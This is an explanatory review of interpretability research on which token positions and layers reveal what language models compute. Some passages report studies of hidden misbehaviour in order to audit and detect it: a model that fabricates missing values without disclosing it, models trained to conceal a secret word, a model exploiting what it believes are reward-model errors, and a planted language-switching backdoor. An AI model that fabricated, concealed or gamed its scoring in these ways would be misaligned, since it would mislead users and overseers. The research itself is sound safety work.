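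In some arithmetic problems, a model computes the answer at one position, rather than only storing information there. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer calculations immediately, without writing out any steps, and removed parts of the computation to find out how little the models needed. In the early layers, they replaced each token's activation with an average that kept the token's identity but not the influence of the rest of the problem. They then let the last position collect information from the other tokens in only a few middle layers, after which only the last position continued computing. Accuracy stayed high on a wide variety of calculations. For such problems, the last position is the right one to read, but only after it has collected this information, because until then the numbers are still at their own tokens.

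When a model writes out its working, the position that holds the relevant information changes from one token to the next. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) studied Olmo-3-7B-Instruct as it added numbers column by column. He read its activations with the Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens that first multiplies an activation by a matrix estimating its average effect on the last layer. In the written step "8+1 (carry) = 9", the lens's five most probable tokens at the position just before the 1 were all variants of the word "carry". The digit 1, the actual next token, ranked 82nd with a probability of 0.00056. A few tokens later, just before the result, the lens gave the correct digit 9 a probability of 0.848.

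Dalton presents this as an illustration, and the contrast is unusually large. Over 30 such steps, the median rank of the carry digit was between 1.5 and 2, depending on the training stage. The ranks also depend heavily on the output matrix used to read the activations. For these figures, Dalton used that of the base model, on which the lens had been fitted. With the fully trained model's own output matrix, the median rank of the carry digit went from 2 to 49,591, while that of the result went only from 1 to 2. A difference between two neighbouring positions can therefore come from the readout as well as from the model.

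### Information repeated along a span

Some information is readable at nearly every token of a passage. Bazzani and Mossing built 62 clerical tasks, such as looking up an identifier or finding a citation, that were impossible because necessary information was missing. They kept only the cases in which Qwen3-8B, over 24 attempts, reliably made up the missing value and didn't disclose it. Some NLA descriptions of the made-up passages contained phrases that revealed the invention, such as "mock license records". The descriptions were about equally likely to mention the invention whichever activation in the passage the researchers read.

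Assumptions about a user can last much longer. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted how often NLA descriptions mentioned each language in five of these transcripts. The descriptions persistently mentioned the language of the eventual reply long before the model wrote anything in it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. In the transcript with the Russian reply, they mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The published curves are averages over stretches of about 5 per cent of a transcript, so individual tokens within a stretch could still have lacked the assumption.

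Information about an author's traits also seems to be spread over many token positions. Bazzani and Mossing took between four and eight activations at random positions in blog posts, learners' essays and old books, and had an NLA describe them. They then asked Qwen3-8B to identify the blogger's age group, the learner's native language or the book's period, using either the descriptions or the text itself. The model was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 ways they worded the request. Information confined to a single token would rarely have turned up in such a small random sample. But the model received the descriptions in groups, so we can't tell from this experiment how often a single description would have been enough.

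Repetition also makes it harder to find out what a model depends on. Dalton blocked later tokens from attending to chosen parts of a written addition. Blocking only the statement that used a carry changed the affected digit barely more often than blocking a random statement did. The preceding statement often gave the same carry, so he then blocked both. The fully trained model's accuracy fell from 92.9 to 53.6 per cent, compared with 78.6 per cent when he blocked a random pair. Blocking either statement alone could have led him to conclude that the model didn't depend on the carry. Blocking both also changed other digits and made the model less likely to finish, so losing access to the carry may not explain the whole drop.

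### What averaging over positions reveals

Bazzani and Mossing directly compared a concentrated signal with a repeated one by averaging activations. Their practical aim was to save money, since a long transcript has too many tokens for an NLA to describe each one. If the NLA receives the mean of $w$ neighbouring activations, one description covers $w$ tokens. But averaging may dilute the signal the researcher is looking for.

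The best window width differed for two kinds of hidden information. On the taboo models, recovery of the secret word fell steadily as the window widened. On the fabrication tasks, detection improved until the window became longer than the made-up passage, and then declined.

A simple calculation reproduces both curves. Suppose that a signal of strength 1 is present at $k$ of the $w$ positions in the window, and that the unrelated content at each position acts as independent noise, also of size 1. Averaging reduces the signal to $k/w$ and the noise to $1/\sqrt{w}$, so their ratio is

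$$\frac{k/w}{1/\sqrt{w}} = \frac{k}{\sqrt{w}}$$

If a secret is present at only one position, $k = 1$, and a window of 16 cuts the ratio to a quarter of that of a single reading. If the signal is present at all 16 positions, $k = 16$ and the ratio is 4, four times that of a single reading. Widening the window to 64 without adding positions that contain the signal lowers the ratio to 2. The best window is therefore exactly as long as the passage that contains the signal.

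In real activations, neighbouring tokens share much of their content, so the noise is not independent and averaging removes less of it. An NLA trained on single activations may also describe an average badly, so Bazzani and Mossing later trained one on averages too. The fabrication scores varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use them to compare versions of the NLA. The curve is a mean over three runs and many stages of training. False alarms were rare, at about 1 per cent on honest transcripts.

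The experiment shows that no single window width works for every purpose. A wide window that improves detection of a false record could hide a secret encoded at a single token.

### Information spread over many positions

In the cases so far, at least one position was informative by itself. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, report a case in which no single position seems to be. They showed the 94-layer Qwen3-235B short pieces of code and asked how many different variables each one assigned a value to. The model had to answer at once, but the researchers first inserted about 100 filler tokens, the same ones for every question. Accuracy improved considerably when the filler was a list of animals, but only a little when it was a list of Fibonacci numbers.

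To find out where the advantage of the animals came from, they used activation patching, which replaces activations in one run with those from another and measures how the output changes. They copied the residual stream from the animal tokens into a run with Fibonacci numbers and calculated how much of the gap in accuracy this closed:

$$\mathrm{recovery} = \frac{\mathrm{patched} - \mathrm{Fibonacci}}{\mathrm{animals} - \mathrm{Fibonacci}}$$

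A value of 1 means the patched run did as well as a run with animals. The researchers also trained linear probes to predict the correct answer from the mean activation over the filler. With five possible answers, guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

| Layer | Recovery from patching the whole filler | Probe accuracy, animals | Probe accuracy, Fibonacci | Probe accuracy, no filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
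| 0 | 0.95 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 30 | 1.14 | 67.3% | 54.0% | 53.3% |
| 60 | 0.40 | 65.3% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| 90 | −0.06 | 69.3% | 44.7% | 48.0% |

The probe on the animal tokens was most accurate at layer 75, where it reached 70.0 per cent, compared with 54.7 per cent for Fibonacci numbers and 56.0 per cent without filler. Patching a single position produced no meaningful recovery, and probing one produced no meaningful signal, although the paper gives no figures for either. Baherwani and colleagues conclude that the useful computation is spread across the whole filler.

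The patching half of this evidence is weaker than it appears. At layer 0, the filler activations cannot contain anything about the question, because the filler is always the same and no attention has taken place. The probe performs at chance there, yet patching recovers 95 per cent of the gap. Patching all the positions at that layer is equivalent to replacing the Fibonacci numbers with animals, while patching one position puts a single animal into a list of numbers, which is unlikely to help much. So the early patches show that the model needs more than one favourable filler token, but they don't show where any reasoning about the code happens. The researchers note that early activations may steer later computation without containing its intermediate results.

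At layer 90, by contrast, the probe can find the answer in the filler more than two thirds of the time, but copying those activations into the other run does not help the model answer. The position that produces the answer may already have received the relevant information from the filler by then. Or the readable information may be a by-product that the model never uses.

The probing result is better evidence that information about the answer is spread out, but it leaves open how. Because a linear probe's score for an answer is a weighted sum, $u \cdot h$, its score for a mean over $n$ positions is the same as the mean of $n$ separate scores:

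$$u \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u \cdot h_i$$

The information could thus be faintly present at every position. If the correct answer shifts the score at each token by a tenth of the noise, one reading is almost useless, but averaging 100 readings with independent noise reduces the noise to the size of the shift. The same result could occur if the model put a clear signal at a single position that varied between questions. A probe trained on the fortieth filler token, for example, would usually miss the signal, while the mean would always include some of it. In that case, one activation would be informative for each question, but it would be hard to find.

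Patching groups of intermediate size, such as 5 or 20 positions, could help separate these possibilities. The paper reports patching only for one position and for the whole filler. Its probe accuracies also look like results from a small test set. After rounding, all are multiples of 1/150, which would fit about 150 questions, and differences of a few percentage points would then mean little. The animals' lead over the two comparisons is larger, at about 9 to 25 points in every reported layer above 0.

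### Positions that contain references

A position can also influence an answer by storing a reference to content stored elsewhere. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes such a mechanism. In its experiments, language models read short stories in which two characters each change the state of an object. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The models then answered a question about what one character believed about an object.

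The researchers swapped internal representations between stories and found that the model gives each character, object and state an ordering ID, an internal label meaning roughly "first character" or "second object". At the token for "beer", the model stores the IDs of the character and object that belong with it. To answer what Bob believes the bottle contains, the model starts at the last position and looks for the token with the matching pair of IDs, from which it retrieves the state's ID, roughly "first state". It then uses this ID in a second lookup to find the word itself and copies "beer" to the last position.

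In the same way, a pointer in a computer program holds the address of some data without holding the data. Between the two lookups, the activation at the last position identifies the right answer but does not yet contain the word. A perfect description of that activation would mention something like "the first state in the story". A judge looking for "beer" would mark this correct description as a failure. To get from the reference to the answer, a researcher would also have to read the activation at the "beer" token.

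Claude's wrong-tool case also involved content from another position. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their explanation with an attribution graph, a map of estimated causal links between features at different positions and layers. The graph contained features for a number ending in 91 on the tokens of the original question, before the model had called the tool. When the model wrote its answer, it attended more strongly to this early result than to the tool's 492. A description of the answer token could reveal that something was wrong with the reported number, but the calculation that produced 491 had taken place earlier, on the tokens of the user's question.

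## Does the choice of layer decide what the explanation shows?

After choosing a token position, a researcher still has to choose a layer. A description of the activation at an early layer may have little in common with a description of the activation at a late layer, even for the same token.

### One calculation, layer by layer

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, followed a calculation up such a column. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which the model answers correctly with 49. The intermediate results are 21, the sum in brackets, and then 42. The team read the activations with the Jacobian lens, which Dalton applied to written addition. The lens ranks the tokens in the vocabulary by how strongly an activation tends to make the model write them, immediately or later.

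At the last position, none of the three numbers appeared in the readout for roughly the first third of the model's layers. All three then rose in the ranking together. The number 21 reached first place about 71 per cent of the way up, and 42 followed roughly 8 percentage points later. The answer, 49, came first only in the final layers. Activation patching showed that the model's output depended on these numbers at the same depths. A researcher with a description of only one layer at this position might learn an intermediate result, only the answer, or nothing about the calculation.

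Content can also disappear in a model's final layers. In another experiment, the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. At a token in the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens's top words went from "arithmetic" to "nine" and then to "seven" over successive layers. In the last few layers, "edly", the rest of the word the model was copying, replaced them.

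A description may leave something out because the model hasn't computed it by that layer, or has already replaced it with something else. The reading method can also cause the omission. Gurnee and colleagues found that on prompts with unstated intermediate steps, the tuned lens tends to show the output instead of those steps. The lens is trained to match the model's final prediction, so its training does little to make it show the steps before that.

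In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran and colleagues found the same order when models answered questions that take two steps of factual recall, such as who is married to the performer of "Imagine". The models identified the performer in early layers and the spouse in later ones. Some wrong answers became right when the researchers copied a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one. This suggests that the models had sometimes finished the first step too late, after the layers that could have carried out the second.

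Gurnee and colleagues tested whether models depend on the first step's result. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model must first identify the animal as a spider, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens assigns each token in the vocabulary a direction in the residual stream. When the team swapped the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left everything else unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the intended new answer in 54 per cent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

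To test whether the "ant" direction already contained some of the answer "6", the researchers also swapped the answers directly, and they varied the layers at which they made each swap. Swapping the animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the model than swapping the answers. Sonnet 4.5 was therefore using the animal before it had worked out the number of legs, and a reading from a later layer might include only the number.

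### NLAs at different layers

In an audit, the choice of layer can decide whether the explanations reveal a model's motive or only the behaviour it causes. The NLA that exposed the invented Oxford study in the misaligned Claude Haiku 3.5 read a layer just before the model's midpoint. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained NLAs for this model at two thirds of its depth, as in their main Claude experiments. Explanations from those NLAs frequently mentioned individual biases, but not reward models. An auditor who used only the later layer would have learned that the model had some odd preferences, but not that it was exploiting what it believed to be known errors in how its answers were scored.

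The team chose the earlier layer because previous researchers had found a feature for reward-model bias there but not at later layers. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would have no such hint, and two thirds of the way up would have been a natural place to start.

The model may have used the general idea to select a particular bias and then stopped representing the idea. But each NLA is trained for one layer, so comparing layers also means comparing different NLAs, and the later one may have been worse at expressing the concept. The earlier feature search found the same result with a different tool, which makes this less likely. But a good layer did not guarantee success. A sparse autoencoder that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained on the same early layer had features for individual biases but none for the concept behind them.

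Bazzani and Mossing made a cleaner comparison by using the same NLA to read different layers. Their baseline NLA for Qwen3-8B was trained only on layer 24, but it can also accept activations from other layers because they have the same length. For six of the taboo models, those with the secret words "snow", "ship", "moon", "jump", "smile" and "flag", the NLA revealed the word more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24.

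An NLA should have an advantage on the layer it was trained on. Here it did better on a layer it wasn't trained on, which is good evidence that the secret had become harder to read by layer 24. But the paper reports this for only six of the 20 taboo models, so it doesn't show that early layers are generally the best place to look for a secret.

In a second test, Bazzani and Mossing built vectors for 58 concepts and added them to the residual stream at layer 12, where a search over layers had shown that such additions influenced the model most effectively and coherently. The NLA mentioned the added concept more reliably when it read layer 12 or 18 than when it read layer 24. This is less surprising than the taboo result, because at layer 12 the vector has just been added and no later layer has altered it. Still, the researchers knew that the concept was in the model, and the layer they had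 trained the NLA on was not the best place to find it. They then trained NLAs that receive many layers at once.

A broader comparison found better results at later layers, though for a different kind of information. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) presents a verbalizer that can explain activations from other models. A small adapter network, trained separately for each layer, converts one activation into a series of vectors that the verbalizer receives in place of word embeddings. The verbalizer then answers questions about the text that produced the activation, such as someone's profession or the text's topic. The researchers tested layers 3, 9, 15, 21, 27 and 33 of Qwen3-4B. Performance generally improved from the early to the middle layers, and the middle-to-late layers gave the best results.

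These texts were at most 64 tokens long, and the questions were about what they said. At an early layer, attention has had few chances to bring information from the rest of the text to the chosen position, so we would expect poor answers there. A middle-to-late layer is a sensible default for questions like these. But the comparison doesn't test for hidden motives or intermediate steps of reasoning, and its average scores could hide individual questions for which an earlier layer would have been better.

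### Features that appear at different depths

Choosing a layer would be easy if everything the model added to the residual stream stayed there in the same form, because a late layer would then contain whatever the earlier ones had. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained one sparse autoencoder on the activations of every layer of a model, treating each activation as a separate example. All the layers shared one dictionary, so the team could follow the same feature from layer to layer. They expected features to switch on at some layer and remain active afterwards.

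For any one token, however, a feature was often active at just one layer, and that layer could be different for another token. To measure this, the researchers turned each feature's activity into a distribution over layers. If $f_j(t,\ell)$ is the activity of feature $j$ at token $t$ after layer $\ell$, the share that belongs to layer $\ell$ is

$$P(L=\ell \mid t, j) = \frac{f_j(t,\ell)}{\sum_{\ell'} f_j(t,\ell')}$$

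The variance of this distribution is zero if the feature is active at only one layer. Suppose a feature is active only at layer 4 for half of the tokens and only at layer 12 for the other half, always with the same strength. The variance for each token is 0, but the variance over all the tokens is 16, because every activation is four layers from the mean of 8.

Features in the Pythia models, a family of small open models, behaved similarly. A feature's variance for a single token was only about 1 to 10 per cent of its variance over all tokens, which was itself 54 to 88 per cent of the variance over all features and tokens combined. A researcher who finds the best layer for a concept on a few test prompts may therefore read the wrong layer on another prompt.

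This finding has other possible explanations. The autoencoder kept only the strongest entries for each activation (32 in the main experiments), so a feature that fell just below the cut-off counted as inactive even though some of the information was still there. The model may also express the same information in a different direction at the next layer, and the autoencoder could then assign it to a different dictionary entry.

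Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for changes of direction by using tuned lenses to translate each layer's activations into a format closer to the last layer's. Features then spread over somewhat more layers for a single token, but the overall pattern remained. In larger models, neighbouring layers were more alike and features were active at more layers. The choice of layer may therefore matter less in today's large models than in the small ones that supplied most of this evidence.

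### Present at a layer but hard to recognise

Some information stays in the column through most of the layers, but in a form that a reader does not recognise. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Gaperon-8B, a model with 32 layers. Its developers had planted a harmless backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model switch from English to French after three particular Latin words (nine tokens in total).

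To locate the trigger's effect, the researchers replaced the embeddings of the trigger tokens with random noise, which made the model continue in English. They then restored the original activation at the last position, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the preference for French returned. Restoring it at the lowest layers did little, because the information was still spread over the trigger's tokens. Recovery rose steeply between layers 3 and 7 as attention heads brought that information together at the last position. The signal then passed through the later layers to the last layer's MLP, which turned it into a preference for French words and accounted for about 62 per cent of the total effect.

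The researchers also trained linear probes to distinguish French from English at each layer. The probes recognised ordinary French text at every layer, but on English text followed by the trigger, they detected almost no sign of French from layer 17 to layer 26. Anyone looking for French in those layers would have concluded that the model was about to continue in English. Yet corrupting the last position at any single layer almost completely removed the model's preference for French.

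Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal travels in a direction at right angles to the one that normally separates French from English. Their measurements make this hard to establish, because the normal direction was poorly defined at layers 16 to 29. Corrupting the last position could also make the output nonsensical, so that test alone doesn't isolate the trigger. The restoration experiment is stronger evidence, because putting the original activation back restored the preference for French.

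The exact depth at which the signal arrives also depends on how the researchers disrupt the trigger. Restoring the last position at layer 3 recovered 1 per cent of the effect when they had used random noise, but 47 per cent when they had replaced the trigger with common English words. They attribute this difference to the noise damaging the trigger's positions so badly that later attention heads could not function normally. By layer 7, the two methods agreed to within about 3 percentage points.

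The probes failed at a narrow task, recognising French. A probe for the trigger might have succeeded at the same layers, and a verbalizer might have mentioned a strange Latin phrase there. But an auditor who did not know about the backdoor would be more likely to look for signs of the behaviour than for the trigger. In this model, the probes detected those signs reliably only at the last layer, where the model is already choosing its next word.

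### A middle band of reportable content

Gurnee and colleagues present a more encouraging case for reading one layer. They argue that a model keeps a small set of concepts, mainly in a band of middle layers, in a common format that many of its internal processes can use. The idea comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience, according to which information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many specialised processes can read. The researchers say the model's set of concepts has many of the functions of the brain's workspace but only some of its architecture, and they take no position on whether models have experiences.

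The evidence depends on how the Jacobian lens works. For each layer, the team estimated how a small change in an activation affects the last layer's vectors at the same position and all later ones. They averaged this effect over positions and 1,000 prompts to obtain a single matrix, which they used in place of all the remaining layers:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_L(t')}{\partial h_\ell(t)}\right]_{t' \ge t} \qquad\quad \mathrm{lens}(h) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{LN}(J_\ell\, h)\big)$$

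An activation's effect on a single prompt depends on what the model is doing at the time. Averaging that effect over many prompts leaves the activation's general tendency to make the model say a particular word. The J-space is the part of an activation that a few of the lens's directions, usually 25 at most, can reproduce. It never accounts for more than 10 per cent of an activation's variance.

The readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers and show the next token in the last few. In the layers between, they often show concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the output, such as a bug in code the model is reading.

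To test whether different processes use the same representation, the team swapped the direction for France with the one for China across a band of middle layers. The same swap made the model answer as if the question were about China, whether the prompt asked for the country's capital, language or continent. They repeated this with other countries, months, animals and number words. The intended answer became the most likely one in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Countries worked best and number words worked poorly.

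The J-space also affected the model's answers far more than its share of the variance would suggest. The researchers split vectors representing whole concepts into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. They then asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and name it. Swapping only the J-space part of the chosen item's vector for that of another item put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the other part, which contained about 93 per cent of the variance, did so in 5 per cent.

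These results make a layer in the middle band a reasonable choice for an auditor looking for something the model could put into words. A researcher can choose the layer without already knowing the secret by checking where the lens produces readable concepts. However, the boundaries of the band may partly reflect the lens. At a low layer, the lens's single averaged matrix has to approximate more of the later layers, so noisy readouts there do not prove that the model hasn't yet formed any concepts.

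The layers within the band also differ from one another. In the arithmetic problem, 21 and 42 reached the top of the ranking at different depths. In another task, the model needed the lens directions of later layers to name a concept, and needed those of earlier layers only when it had to avoid mentioning it. A description from one layer could therefore contain the right concept without showing what the model would do with it.

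The paper's claim also covers only part of what a model does. The lens detects only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the researchers describe it as an approximate and incomplete picture of the workspace. More importantly, many tasks do not depend on the J-space. In one experiment, the researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with that for "French" while the model read a Spanish passage. When asked to name the language, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it chose Victor Hugo. But when it only had to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was in the readout in every case, so a correct description of the activation would not have shown which tasks relied on it.

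In some tasks, the relevant concept barely appears in the readout. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model 11 passages with line breaks at a regular width. When they asked it how many characters a line contained, numbers appeared in the readout, and changing them changed the answer. When the model continued the text instead, it broke the lines at about the right width, but almost no numbers appeared in the readout, and the same change didn't affect where the lines ended. The model tracked line length in some other form, which this lens would miss at any layer.

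## Do explanations improve when the reader gets more layers and positions?

A researcher who doesn't know which token or layer to read can give the explanation method activations from more tokens or layers. Several groups have tried this with activation oracles and NLAs, which often did better with the extra activations. But the improvement varies a lot from test to test, and extra activations can also let the method recover more of the text, which makes the results harder to interpret.

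### Activation oracles that read several layers

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on three layers of the target model, but each example contained activations from only one of them. A researcher working alone later changed the input so that an oracle receives several layers together. With $K$ token positions and $N$ layers, the prompt contains $N \times K$ placeholder tokens instead of $K$, in one block per layer:

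$$\big(\underbrace{v_{1,1},\,\dots,\,v_{1,K}}_{\text{lowest chosen layer}},\;\dots,\;\underbrace{v_{N,1},\,\dots,\,v_{N,K}}_{\text{highest chosen layer}}\big)$$

The software adds each activation to its placeholder with the same scaling as before. The oracle's attention can then select the most useful layer for a question or combine several.

The researcher trained seven of these oracles for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, each receiving activations from three or six layers. The test consisted of yes-no questions about short texts, divided into 14 tasks. Seven tasks also appeared in training and seven were new, such as deciding whether a text is in English or whether a headline is about China. The activations came from a single token near the end of each text, so the six-layer oracles received more layers but no additional positions.

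Average accuracy on the new tasks rose with every increase in the number of layers, but adding layers made little difference on the tasks from training. The ranges below cover training sets of different sizes, and the single-layer scores are derived from the reported improvements.

| Target model | Layers read | Average accuracy on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 3 | 71.6–72.2% |
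| Qwen3-4B | 6 | 73.7–76.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 75.6–77.5% |

The largest improvements were in identifying the language of a text and telling whether a sentence is about one person or several. On these tasks, the single-layer oracle for Qwen3-4B was right about 60 per cent of the time, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, while the six-layer oracle was right 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

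Extra training data can't explain the gain. The original oracles learned context prediction from 600,000 examples, with 200,000 positions drawn separately for each of the three layers. The multi-layer oracles used 200,000 positions in total and read all their layers at each one. The smallest multi-layer training set had about 390,000 examples, compared with about a million for the original, and the oracles trained on it still beat the single-layer ones. The researcher also kept the original training settings. The amount of computation still differed, because an oracle that reads six layers processes six times as many placeholders for every question.

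The experiment also doesn't show whether the oracles combined information from several layers or were just more likely to receive the right layer. The researcher suspects that a model works out language and grammatical number in early layers, which an oracle reading the middle of the model would miss. In that case, a single-layer oracle trained on an early layer might do equally well, but the comparison didn't include one.

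Karvonen and colleagues' tests make it less likely that the average gain came from one layer that happened to work well. Their oracles classified texts about equally well from layers at a quarter, half and three quarters of the model's depth, and from layers at a third and two thirds, which they had not been trained on. Accuracy dropped substantially only at the very bottom of the model. These results are also averages, so individual tasks could still have had their own best layers.

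When reading a single layer, a later team's oracle did best at layer 22, about 62 per cent of the way up the model. Giving it five neighbouring layers, 21 to 25, improved the results further, especially when it had to describe how fine-tuning had changed a model. But the team concluded that one layer at around 65 per cent of the model's depth would provide most of the benefit. Neighbouring layers share much of their content, so five layers spread across the whole model might have helped more.

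Much of the advantage of reading several layers may therefore be protection against choosing a bad one. This is still useful in an audit, because an auditor looking for an unknown secret has no way to recognise the right answer, and so can't try every layer and keep the one that reveals it.

### One token or the whole sequence

Activation oracles can also read many positions at a single layer, and Karvonen and colleagues compared this with reading one position. For the single readings, they picked the token where they expected the information to be concentrated, such as the token that opens the assistant's turn in the taboo models. For the other readings, they provided the activations of every token in the prompt.

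The full sequence worked better than a single token on every test except the taboo models, where the single token was noticeably better. Oracles trained only on the LatentQA conversations succeeded on the taboo models 21.6 per cent of the time with one token and 4.4 per cent with the full sequence. On models that had secretly learned the user's gender, the last ten tokens worked best, giving 99.5 per cent accuracy compared with 97.0 per cent for the full sequence. Those ten tokens include the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's.

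In the taboo result, the oracle did worse with the full sequence than with a single token, even though the full sequence includes that token. The extra activations don't remove any information, and an ideal reader would ignore the useless ones, but a trained oracle can fail to find one informative activation among many uninformative ones. Karvonen and colleagues still recommend the full sequence as the default, because an auditor usually doesn't know which token is informative.

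Questions about reasoning seem to benefit from more tokens. The team that searched for the best layer also tested one of Karvonen and colleagues' oracles on Qwen3-8B at points where the model was about to abandon a line of reasoning and try something else. The oracle had to explain why, and its answers received a score out of 5:

| Activations provided | Average score |
|---|---|
| last token only | 1.26 |
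| last 5 tokens | 1.54 |
| last 20 tokens | 1.94 |
| last 50 tokens | 2.10 |

The team concluded that the reasons for such a change are spread over dozens or hundreds of tokens. They also asked Qwen3-8B the same questions, giving it the full text instead of activations. With only the last activation, the oracle did worse than Qwen3-8B did with the text. It needed activations from about 20 tokens to match those answers and 50 to exceed them. Even the best score was less than half of the maximum.

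Fifty activations also reveal a good deal about the 50 tokens they come from. An oracle that recovered those tokens could interpret a longer piece of the model's written reasoning, and its answers might improve for that reason alone.

### Wider natural language autoencoders

Bazzani and Mossing trained several wider NLAs for Qwen3-8B and tested them on the same evaluations as a baseline NLA that reads one activation.

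| NLA | What the verbalizer receives | What the reconstructor rebuilds | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | layer 24 at one position | the same activation | 3 |
| Multilayer | layers 8 to 35 at one position | layer 24 at that position | 3 |
| Attention-pooling | the same 28 activations, plus a summary of earlier positions | layer 24 at the current position | 3 |
| Multi-position | 12 consecutive positions | the last of the 12 activations | 2 |
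| Multiscale | layers 8 to 35, each averaged over 1 to 256 positions | the average for layer 24 | 3 |

The multilayer NLA revealed the secret word more reliably in the six taboo models where the baseline had done better on an early layer. It was also more sensitive to concepts that the researchers had added to the residual stream at layer 12. They did not find this surprising, since layer 12 was now part of the input. On the remaining evaluations, it did about as well as the baseline or better.

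Adding earlier positions is more difficult, because a text can have thousands of them. The attention-pooling NLA compresses them into one extra vector. Let $H_t$ be a matrix whose rows are the layer-24 activations at all positions before $t$. The extra vector is

$$z(t) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\tau\,\hat{q}\,\hat{K}^{\top}\big)\,V$$

$$\hat{q} = \frac{h_{24}(t)}{\lVert h_{24}(t)\rVert}, \qquad K = H_t W_K^{\top}, \qquad V = H_t W_V^{\top}$$

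where $\hat{K}$ is $K$ with every row scaled to length 1. This works much like an attention head with the current activation as the query, so $z(t)$ is a weighted average of the rows of $V$. Training sets the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ and the number $\tau$, which determines how strongly the best matches dominate the average.

The pooled vector improved results on only one evaluation, identifying the period in which a book was written. On the others, the attention-pooling NLA performed about as well as the multilayer one. The multi-position NLA, which receives 12 activations separately rather than as an average, also beat the baseline at identifying the period. It showed no clear difference on the other evaluations, except that it did worse on the taboo models early in training. With only two training runs, small differences would have been hard to detect.

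The multiscale NLA addresses the cost of describing a long transcript one token at a time. For a window of $w$ tokens that ends at position $t$, its input at layer $\ell$ is the average

$$\frac{\hat{h}_\ell(t-w+1) + \dots + \hat{h}_\ell(t)}{w}$$

where $\hat{h}_\ell(s)$ is the activation at position $s$, scaled to length 1.

Three quarters of the multiscale NLA's training examples used a window of one token, and the rest used windows of 4, 16, 64 or 256. With wide windows, it recovered secret words and added concepts better than the multilayer NLA, which had never trained on averages, so it reduced some of the damage that averaging does to a concentrated signal. With a window of one token, the two performed similarly on most evaluations, but the multiscale NLA did better on the taboo models, and Bazzani and Mossing do not know why.

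Other research suggests that an average over tokens can represent the general meaning of a text well. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, averaged a model's hidden states over the tokens it had generated. They checked whether items whose averages were close together were also close in reference representations of language, images and proteins. The averages matched these references better than the hidden state of any single token did. But general meaning probably leaves traces at many tokens, so this result doesn't carry over to a secret that appears at only one.

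None of the changes improved results on two evaluations, guessing a blogger's age group and judging whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. In the second, Qwen3-8B received 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. If the model answered the last question wrongly, the researchers asked it again without the misleading square. They counted the original answer as influenced by the hint if the new answer was correct, and as not influenced if the answer stayed the same. A judge model then had to use the NLA's description of the activation at the last square to tell the two kinds of case apart. There were 438 cases of each kind, matched for difficulty.

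Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may not contain the missing information. Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model, also has more trouble inferring a blogger's age from the text than a book's period or a writer's native language. The hint test requires predicting what the model would have done with a different prompt, and the model's activations on the actual prompt may contain little information about that.

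Position could also be part of the reason. The last square comes before the model's answer, and the wider NLAs added layers and earlier positions but no later ones. If the hint mainly takes effect when the model selects an option, every input in the comparison lacked the relevant activations.

### The gains of the "improved" NLA

Bazzani and Mossing combined several changes into what they call an improved NLA, which beat the baseline on most of their evaluations. This is their most prominent result, but it doesn't isolate the effect of wider input, because the improved NLA was also trained for factual accuracy.

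The researchers took the attention-pooling NLA after its usual 500 training steps and trained it for 50 more, with an additional reward from Claude Opus 4.8. Claude received the document up to the point of the activation, along with four possible continuations, and scored each description for accuracy. The new reward accounted for about half of the variation in the total reward.

The additional training made the descriptions' claims about the text substantially more accurate. It also made the NLA less sensitive to added concepts, but did not meaningfully worsen its results on the other evaluations. In an earlier attempt, a longer period of the same training produced vague descriptions. For example, the NLA described an announcement about Korean courses as an "academic event or presentation" at a "likely university setting".

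The judge could check only claims about the document and its likely continuations, and was instructed to neither reward nor penalise claims about an author's intentions or the model's inner state. The extra reward therefore encouraged accurate descriptions of the text but gave no direct incentive to describe what the model was doing with it.

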